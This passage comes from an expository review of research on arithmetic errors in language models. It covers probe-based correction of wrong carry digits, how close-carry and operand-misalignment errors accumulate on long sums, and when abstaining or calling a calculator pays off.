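2. It lists the plausible carries, which are all the whole numbers that result from rounding down a value within a tolerance $\delta$ of the estimate:

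$$\mathcal{K}(\delta) = \{\lfloor \phi \rfloor : \hat{\Phi} - \delta \le \phi \le \hat{\Phi} + \delta\}.$$

3. It adds each plausible carry to $\hat{r}$ and takes the last digit. If one of the results matches the model's digit, it keeps that digit.
4. Otherwise, it overwrites the model's digit with the last digit of $\hat{r} + \lfloor \hat{\Phi} \rfloor$.

For example, a model might correctly write 4 in a column with a raw sum of 3 and a carry potential of 1.96. If the probes return 3 and 2.03, then with no tolerance the only plausible carry is 2, and the algorithm would replace the correct 4 with a 5. With a tolerance of 0.1, the range runs from 1.93 to 2.13, so the plausible carries are 1 and 2. A carry of 1 gives 3 + 1 = 4, which matches the model's answer, so the algorithm keeps the digit.

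In the failed twelve-digit sum from earlier, Qwen3-4B wrote 9 instead of 8 in a column with a raw sum of 18 and a carry potential of 0.899. If both probes output the true values, a tolerance of 0.1 gives a range from 0.799 to 0.999. The only plausible carry is 0, which gives 8, so the algorithm overwrites the 9 with the correct digit. A tolerance of 0.12 would extend the range to 1.019 and make a carry of 1 plausible too, so the 9 would pass the check and stay in the answer.

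### Small gains on long sums

The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B on the test sums. "Corrected" is the share of originally wrong digits that the method fixed, and "preserved" is the share of originally right digits that it left unchanged.

| Method | Wrong digits corrected | Right digits preserved | Digits right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency check, tolerance 0.1 | 30.46% | 98.13% | 89.56% |
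| Replacement | 31.73% | 97.65% | 89.13% |
| Steering | 30.58% | 96.97% | 88.27% |
| Consistency check, tolerance 0 | 44.39% | 94.07% | 87.27% |
| No correction | | | 86.26% |
| Re-prompting | 0.08% | 99.98% | 79.90% |

The consistency check did best, but only by 0.43 percentage points over replacement. Both methods leave more than two-thirds of the wrong digits uncorrected.

A user needs the whole number to be right. Wen and colleagues report this stricter measure for three models, with operands of ten digits for the two smaller ones and twelve for Qwen3-8B:

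| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 28.1% | 31.7% | 56.3% |
| Re-prompting | 26.1% | 32.1% | 53.6% |
| Steering | 28.2% | 30.1% | 57.7% |
| Replacement | 30.0% | 37.8% | 64.4% |
| Consistency check, tolerance 0 | 23.2% | 34.7% | 43.9% |
| Consistency check, tolerance 0.05 | 29.0% | 37.3% | 53.5% |
| Consistency check, tolerance 0.1 | 32.4% | 35.8% | 57.1% |

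When the researchers varied the tolerance in steps of 0.01, Qwen3-4B did best at 0.12, with 33.0% of its answers completely right, compared with 28.1% without correction. This probably overstates the improvement slightly, because they seem to have picked the best tolerance on the same sums they used to report the results.

With no tolerance, the check raised the share of correct digits but lowered the share of correct answers. A single false correction makes a correct answer wrong, and most of these sums have eleven digits. If a method has a 94.07% chance of preserving each correct digit, independently of the others, a fully correct eleven-digit answer stays correct only 51% of the time, compared with 81% if the chance is 98.13%.

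The check accepts either carry when the carry potential is near a whole number. This tolerance protects correct digits, but also the errors that the noise formula predicts. At a noise level of 0.05, about 98% of predicted off-by-one errors have a carry potential within 0.1 of a whole number. If the probe read the carry potential exactly, the check would let nearly all of them through. Many of the errors it does correct must therefore have a carry potential further from a whole number than the formula predicts, or be corrected only because the probe's reading is wrong in a helpful direction.

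The results for the fifth digit support the same conclusion. The check corrected 96 of 657 off-by-one errors (15%) and 12 of 48 larger errors (25%), though with so few larger errors, the difference could be due to chance. Wen and colleagues take the fact that 89% of the corrected errors were off by one as confirmation that the method mainly targets wrong carries. But off-by-one errors made up 93% of all errors, so they were slightly underrepresented among the corrected ones.

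Wen and colleagues tested the check only on addition, and Bolton and colleagues' results on multiplication suggest that it would be harder to apply there.

### Two meanings of "corrected"

The 11.8% that Sun and colleagues report for re-prompting can't be compared with the 30.46% that Wen and colleagues report for the consistency check. The two groups calculate their percentages over different sets, although Wen and colleagues say they follow the earlier definitions.

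| Measure | Sun and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Share of flagged wrong steps that become right | Share of all wrong digits that become right |
| Preservation | Share of falsely flagged right steps that stay unchanged | Share of all right digits that stay unchanged |

The results depend heavily on which set of digits is counted. The consistency check replaces every digit it flags with a different one, so it makes every right digit it flags wrong. By Sun and colleagues' definition, its preservation would be 0% instead of 98.13%, but its correction rate would be much higher. At a tolerance of 0.1, it changed 6.46% of all digits, which implies that it corrected roughly 85% of the wrong digits it flagged.

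Under Wen and colleagues' definitions, the re-prompting test on word problems has a correction rate of about 6% and a preservation rate of at least 99.7%. The tasks still differ, since the re-prompting test counts whole results in word problems and Wen and colleagues' test counts single digits in long sums.

### The re-prompting result that doesn't add up

Re-prompting appears to have hurt Qwen3-4B badly, but the published figures contradict each other. By Wen and colleagues' definitions, the share of right digits after correction should be

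$$0.8626 \times 0.9998 + 0.1374 \times 0.0008 = 0.8625.$$

The reported figure is 79.90%. To cause a fall that large, the method would have to make at least 7% of the correct digits wrong, not 0.02%. The same calculation reproduces the re-prompting results for Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B to within about 0.1 percentage points, so the problem is specific to Qwen3-4B.

The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, which may be a misprint. Or the researchers may have compared each digit with what the model would have written at that point in the corrected run, not with its original answer. In that case, the second attempts could have changed almost no correct digits directly, while the added messages made the model less accurate on later digits. This would also help explain why replacement raised Gemma's digit accuracy to 84.99%, when the published correction and preservation rates imply only 80.1%.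 Correcting an early digit can prevent later mistakes. But the paper doesn't confirm this reading, so the 0.08% and 99.98% figures shouldn't be used as evidence.

Re-prompting didn't help much in either study. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the key-value cache, which stores what attention needs from earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute it. A message saying that a step was wrong leaves that step's stored values in place, and they can still influence the model. They also suggest that a message in words is too weak to change errors the model makes with high confidence.

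They tested neither explanation. A simpler one is that the model is adding the same operands again, probably by the same method. If its error on a given sum is consistent, as the results on carry errors suggest, a second attempt will often repeat it.

*Latent Phase-Shift Rollback* (2026) describes a method that removes the mistake from the cache. When a monitor detects a suspicious change in the residual stream, the method deletes the last token, restores the cache to its earlier state, adds a correction vector at one layer and generates the token again. The vector is essential if the model always writes the highest-scoring token, because without it the model would produce the same wrong digit again. Testing the method on the same sums with and without the deletion would show how much harm the cached mistake does.

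### Do the probes supply the arithmetic?

Wen and colleagues use the consistency check mainly to support their account of how the model adds. They argue that its success confirms that the model retains correct information even when it writes a wrong digit. In a summary on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, they write more cautiously that models "may internally retain correct arithmetic components".

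The results for replacement make the stronger claim doubtful. Replacement got more answers completely right than the check did on both Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B, by more than seven percentage points on the latter. On Qwen3-4B, the check did better only with a suitable tolerance. Without one, it got 23.2% of answers right, compared with 30.0% for replacement. The check's advantage there may come from leaving doubtful digits alone, which replacement could also do if it overwrote a digit only when its probe was confident.

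If one small network trained on correct digits works about as well as the check, both may succeed because their probes finish the addition from partial information. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) likewise warns that a probe may rely on features that the model does not use when scoring answers.

Wen and colleagues reply that replacement depends on external supervision, whereas the consistency check relies on the model's "own internal coherence". This is partly right, since the check uses two intermediate quantities and keeps any digit that fits them. But the probes for those quantities also learned from true labels, the raw sum and the carry potential, which together determine the correct digit. With perfect probes and no tolerance, the check would correct every error, even if the model's own calculation was incoherent.

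To test the model's coherence, the probes would have to report the values the model uses, including the wrong ones. Suppose the true carry potential is 1.96, but the model estimates 2.03 and writes 5 instead of 4. If the probe also reported 2.03, the 5 would look consistent and the check would keep the error. If errors arise in the estimate, as the noise formula assumes, the probe can correct them only by returning a value closer to the truth than the model's own estimate. A probe that reports the model's own estimate could correct an error only if it arose later, when the model turned a good estimate into a digit.

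The raw sum appears suddenly at layer 24, which is some evidence against the probes doing the whole addition themselves, since probes that could add the operand digits might have done so at earlier layers. But Wen and colleagues didn't test whether those digits were readable at that token in the earlier layers. The layer 5 control by Sun and colleagues doesn't rule out the possibility for Qwen3-4B either, because the Qwen3-4B probes were trained on 8,000 sums with nearly 90,000 answer digits, which gave them far more opportunity to learn some arithmetic than the probes in the control had.

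A model can fail to use a correct value even when the task involves no arithmetic that a probe could do itself. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) tested a model on producing the right value from about 50 candidates. When the model chose the wrong one, a linear probe on the last layer found the right one 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. This makes Wen and colleagues' interpretation more plausible, but it doesn't show that the same thing happens with carries.

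*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) uses a small probe to control its capacity, and the consistency check could benefit from the same precaution. The check's two probes could also be trained only on digits the model got right and then tested on its errors, so that they couldn't learn Qwen3-4B's typical mistakes from the training examples. If the check still corrected about 30% of the wrong digits, that would be much stronger evidence that the hidden state already contained the correct components.

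## Long numbers and the choice to abstain

Even with the best correction method, Qwen3-4B got about two-thirds of its long sums wrong. A model that can't correct its answers can abstain, by withholding an answer or passing the problem to a calculator. How useful abstaining is depends on how often the model errs, and errors become much more common as numbers get longer.

*AI-rithmetic* measures this in six models, most of them far larger than the models in the probe studies. The Google researchers drew two random numbers of equal length and asked each model for only their sum. They did this 100 times for every length from 1 to 100 digits, or 10,000 sums per model. Every model without a calculator fell well below 100% accuracy as the numbers grew, and most already had a noticeable error rate at 20 digits.

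Longer sums weren't always harder. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. It processes digits in groups of three from the left, so any other length leaves a shorter group at the end.

### Misaligned operands and close carries

Misalignments and close carry errors together account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In a misalignment, the model shifts one operand sideways. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched those of a sum with one operand shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

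An error counted as a close carry error if the first wrong digit from the left was one too high and the next column to the right totaled 9, or if the digit was one too low and that column totaled 10. These totals include any carry into the column. Most of Claude's errors were of this kind, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the operands.

For two operands, a close carry corresponds exactly to a range of carry potentials. If the next column totals $t$, and $f$ is the part of that column's own carry potential after the decimal point, then

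$$\Phi = \frac{t + f}{10}, \qquad 0 \le f < 1.$$

A total of 9 puts the carry potential between 0.9 and 1, and a total of 10 puts it between 1 and 1.1, so a close carry has a potential within 0.1 of the threshold of 1. These large models make carry errors where Wen and colleagues' account of Qwen3-4B predicts, but nobody has probed the large models' hidden states to see whether the mechanism is the same.

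A probe that accurately reads the carry potential cannot detect misalignment, because the carry potential depends only on the correctly aligned operands and is the same whether or not the model has shifted a number. A sum with no close carries can therefore still be badly wrong. A probe for the correct digit might detect the error, but only if the hidden state still contains that digit when the model is adding the wrong columns, and no study has tested whether it does.

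A rough estimate would often catch a misalignment without any probe. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is about 680,000, so the answer can't begin with 5679. Close carry errors are harder to spot because they usually leave most of the answer correct.

### A coin flip at every close carry

The researchers propose a simple model of how close carry errors accumulate. The language model writes every digit correctly until it reaches a close carry, where it errs with probability $p$. Each close carry is a separate coin flip with the same $p$, so a sum with $n$ of them comes out right with probability

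$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-p)^n.$$

In 4,827 + 3,175 = 8,002, the columns total 12, 10, 10 and 8 from right to left, including carries. The two totals of 10 are close carries. If the model fails on 5% of close carries, it gets this sum right with probability $0.95^2$, or about 90%.

About 20% of columns in random sums are close carries, so a small $p$ does a lot of damage in long numbers:

| Digits per operand | Typical number of close carries | Sums right if p = 2% | Sums right if p = 5% |
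|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 96% | 90% |
| 20 | 4 | 92% | 81% |
| 50 | 10 | 82% | 60% |
| 100 | 20 | 67% | 36% |

To test the coin-flip model, the researchers selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically have about 75 digits. They set $p$ to match each language model's overall success rate on these sums, leaving out answers with other kinds of error. They then counted how many close carries the language model got right before its first mistake. If the coin flips are independent, these counts should follow a geometric distribution, in which each higher count is a little less likely than the one before. The counts often fit this distribution closely, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several language models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry, probably because they are more accurate on the final digits in general.

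If the noise formula is correct, a single $p$ for all close carries can't be exactly right. In 4,827 + 3,175, the carry potential is 1.02 for the hundreds column and 1.002 for the thousands column. At a noise level of 0.05, the risk of a wrong carry is about 34% for the first and 48% for the second, but only about 2% for a carry potential at the edge of the close range, 0.9 or 1.1. Averaging over all close carries hides these differences. The counts could still look independent, because the exact carry potentials vary almost at random from one close carry to the next.

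Newer models may do better than the ones in this test, which date from 2024 and 2025. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) tested the open model Qwen3-32B on sums of two numbers, without tools and with its reasoning mode off. When asked for the sum alone, it got 26% right at 35 digits and 13% at 50. Asking for step-by-step work lowered accuracy at 35 digits to 14%, while giving the model a detailed rule for adding one column at a time raised it to 39%.

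The written steps were a poor guide to whether the answer was right. With the rule in the prompt, Qwen3-32B got 594 of 1,000 sums right, but the steps it wrote led to its answer in only 28 of those. It usually removed the right digits from the operands but then recorded wrong carries and output digits. A system that rejected every answer that didn't follow from the written steps would have rejected 95% of the correct ones.

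### Coverage and the threshold

Two numbers describe how well a model abstains. Coverage is the share of problems it answers. The other number is the error rate among those answers, which matters most to someone who relies on them. If a detector gives each answer a risk score $s$ and the model answers only when $s$ is below a threshold $\tau$, then

$$\text{coverage} = P(s < \tau), \qquad \text{error rate} = P(\text{wrong} \mid s < \tau).$$

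Lowering the threshold withholds more wrong answers but also more right ones. The table shows a hypothetical detector at three thresholds. The error rate for short sums is Gemma 2 2B's 1.04% on three-digit addition, and the rate for long sums is Qwen3-4B's 71.9% on adding three ten-digit numbers.

| Threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Short sums: coverage | Short sums: error rate | Long sums: coverage | Long sums: error rate |
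|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.04% | 100% | 71.9% |
| High | 50% | 2% | 97.5% | 0.53% | 63.5% | 56.6% |
| Medium | 80% | 8% | 91.3% | 0.23% | 40.2% | 35.7% |
| Low | 95% | 20% | 79.2% | 0.07% | 26.1% | 13.8% |

The detector separates right from wrong answers equally well on short and long sums. On short sums, the low threshold leaves about one wrong answer in 1,500. On long sums, it refuses three-quarters of the problems, and one in seven of the remaining answers is still wrong. The detector's AUROC would not show this difference because it would be the same for both.

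### Mostly false alarms

The opposite problem appears when errors are rare, because even an accurate detector can then flag more right answers than wrong ones. The balanced test sets of Sun and colleagues don't show this. Suppose one of their detectors catches 95% of errors and passes 95% of right answers, which is close to their best overall accuracy. In 100,000 ordinary three-digit sums, Gemma would make 1,040 errors. The detector would catch 988 of them but also flag 4,948 right answers, so only about 17% of its flags would be correct.

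The exact figure depends on the prompt. In another part of the study, Gemma got between 98.3% and 98.6% of three-digit sums right, depending on how many solved examples the prompt contained. At the corresponding error rates of 1.4% to 1.7%, between 21% and 25% of the alarms would be correct.

Abstaining can be useful even when only a small share of the alarms are correct. In the 1.04% case, the model would answer 94.1% of the sums and get only 52 of those 94,064 answers wrong, an error rate of 0.055%, or about a nineteenth of the original. It would also withhold 4,948 right answers, which is a small loss if a calculator can solve the flagged problems but a large one if the user gets no answer.

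### Eleven chances to raise a false alarm

A detector that checks every digit is also more likely to wrongly flag a correct answer when the answer is long. At a tolerance of 0.1, the consistency check of Wen and colleagues wrongly flags 1.87% of Qwen3-4B's correct digits. If the false flags are independent, a model that abstained after any flag would withhold about 19% of its correct eleven-digit answers. To keep that share below 5%, the check could wrongly flag at most 0.47% of correct digits, or about 0.1% for 50-digit answers.

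The published rates also allow a rough estimate of how well such a rule would work. Wen and colleagues report how many digits the check changed and how many right digits it left alone, which implies that it flagged about 35% of Qwen3-4B's wrong digits and 30% of Qwen3-8B's. Wrong answers contained about two wrong digits on average. If every wrong answer had exactly two, and the flags were independent, abstaining after any flag would give these results:

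| Model and operands | Error rate without abstention | Estimated coverage | Estimated error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, three ten-digit numbers | 71.9% | 48% | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B, three twelve-digit numbers | 43.7% | 71% | 28% |

Qwen3-4B would refuse half the problems and still get more than half of its answers wrong. This estimate could be off in either direction, because flags may cluster in the same answers and some wrong answers contain only one wrong digit. The result is poor mainly because the check misses about two-thirds of wrong digits, which lets many wrong answers through.

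A better rule would combine the risks of all the digits. If a detector gives digit $i$ a probability $q_i$ of being the first mistake once all earlier digits are right, the risk for the whole answer is

$$1 - \prod_i (1 - q_i).$$

An eleven-digit answer has about a 20% risk of error if each digit has a 2% risk, or if one digit has a 20% risk and the rest are nearly certain. A model that uses the total risk could abstain in both cases, but a rule that checks for a single suspicious digit would catch only the second. The total is accurate only if the risk estimate for each digit is accurate, and a detector trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect digits will greatly overestimate those risks unless someone recalibrates it to the natural error rate.

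This calculation also comes too late to save much work. The model must write the whole answer before every digit has a score, although it can stop early once the risk passes the threshold. A probe applied only to the question could trigger abstention sooner, but it would have to predict many carries that the model hasn't computed yet.

### What researchers have tested on longer numbers

Sun and colleagues' test on operands of up to 99,999 provides little evidence of how performance changes with length. If the researchers drew the operands evenly from the range, about 90% had five digits. The detectors also read only the first digit of the answer, and in longer sums the first mistake can occur much later, where such a detector would miss it.

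Wen and colleagues probed every digit of the answer, as a system that abstains on long sums would need to do. But they tested each model on only one operand length, so the results don't show whether probes trained on one length work on another. Both groups used their probes to change answers, and neither let the model decline to answer.

Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025) combine steering with abstention in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*. Wen and colleagues cite it as an example of using small classifiers to detect error states, but leave it out of their comparison of correction methods. In such a method, "abstention" can mean either declining to steer or withholding the answer. Declining to steer when the system isn't confident of an improvement can prevent new mistakes, but the user still receives the model's original answer, including any mistakes in it. Withholding answers reduces the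 number of those original mistakes that reach the user.

No published study appears to have measured coverage and error rates for a hidden-state detector on long sums. Wen and colleagues' data would be enough for a first test, which would involve scoring every digit with the detector, combining those scores into a risk for each answer, and plotting the error rate against coverage. The plot should also include a baseline that uses the gap between the model's own scores for its top two digits.

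### A readable digit doesn't guarantee a longer sum

Barman and colleagues tested whether a model whose hidden states represent sums more clearly also handles long numbers better. They trained two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on 50,000 additions of numbers with up to 15 digits. They trained one in the ordinary way. For the other, they added a numerical description of each operand to the model's usual input and trained the hidden states to represent properties such as digit position and carries. Both versions wrote their answers as ordinary text.

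The researchers then used linear probes to read the last digits of the sum from the hidden state just before the answer.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With added number information |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit of the sum, read by a probe | 12.7% | 84.8% |
| Last two digits of the sum, read by a probe | 1.4% | 9.6% |
| Sums right, up to 15 digits | 94.44% | 97.69% |
| Sums right, 16 or 17 digits | 0.10% | 26.65% |
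| Sums right, 18 or 19 digits | 0.00% | 0.10% |

The added information made the last digit much easier to read and helped with slightly longer numbers. But accuracy collapsed almost completely on numbers three or four digits longer than the training range. Barman and colleagues conclude that better access to numerical information inside a model isn't enough for it to add longer numbers reliably.

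The conclusion is reasonable, but the probes tested little of what long addition requires. They used only operands from 0 to 999, so it is unknown whether the last digit remained readable in the sums the model got wrong. The tens digit, unlike the last digit, depends on a carry, and the probe seems to have barely read it, since a probe that got the last digit right 84.8% of the time and picked the tens digit at random would already get both right 8.5% of the time. The model may therefore have failed on longer numbers because it computed carries poorly, couldn't find the right columns, or both.

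Results for Qwen3-0.6B suggest that lining up digits by column matters. Barman and colleagues trained the model on numbers with up to 20 digits. On numbers with 23 or 24 digits, it got no sums right after ordinary training, 10.35% right with the added number information, and 34.20% right when given position markers instead, which help it line up the digits. The markers contain no information about carries, so this improvement is consistent with the large share of misalignment errors made by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

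A detector can fail on longer numbers just as the model does. The improved Llama-3.2-1B got about 2% of answers wrong within its training range and 99.9% wrong at 18 or 19 digits. A threshold chosen on shorter numbers would therefore be based on data where most answers are right. For this model, answering up to 15 digits and refusing everything longer is a better abstention rule than anything a probe is likely to provide. General-purpose models have no such clear cutoff, as Qwen3-32B's slower decline shows, but any proposed detector should at least beat a rule based on length.

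### When to call the calculator

A calculator gives the exact sum of two long numbers at once, so a user who wants the sum doesn't need a model that can abstain. Even an abstention rule based on counting close carries makes little sense, because a program has to add the numbers column by column to count them.

In *AI-rithmetic*, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was the only system tested whose accuracy did not fall significantly as the numbers got longer. It usually wrote a short Python script to compute the sum. It still made some mistakes, either because it didn't use the tool or because it copied the result incorrectly.

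Calling a calculator only for flagged sums would save calls. Whether the saving is worth the remaining errors depends on the costs. Suppose the calculator is always right, a call costs $c$ and a wrong answer costs $L$. A call pays off when

$$P(\text{wrong}) > \frac{c}{L}.$$

For Gemma's short sums, answers flagged by the detector that is right 95% of the time have a 17% risk of error, and unflagged answers have a 0.055% risk. If a wrong answer is more than about 1,800 times as bad as a calculator call, all the sums should go to the calculator, including the unflagged ones. If it is less than six times as bad, none should. The detector is useful only in the wide range between these limits.

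On Qwen3-4B's long sums, the range almost disappears. By the rough estimate above, 53% of the unflagged answers would be wrong, so calling the calculator for every sum is worthwhile once a wrong answer is about twice as bad as an extra call. In any realistic use, a wrong answer is probably at least that bad.

The case for a detector is stronger when the arithmetic isn't marked as arithmetic. A model writing a report may add two figures mid-sentence without calling a tool, and a warning at that point could trigger the call. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues tried this. The nearest evidence is the test on free-form word problems, where the best detector was right 72.1% of the time on a balanced set of right and wrong answers. If it were equally accurate on both, it would send more than a quarter of the right answers to the calculator and miss more than a quarter of the errors.

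A simpler system could send every addition to the calculator without predicting which ones the model would get wrong. It would need to recognize the operands and the operation, but a detector-based system must also do this before it can call the calculator. The detector would add protection when the model skips the tool, one of the two failures in Gemini's results. It might not help with the other, copying a number incorrectly, because a probe trained on addition errors has not been trained on examples of that mistake.
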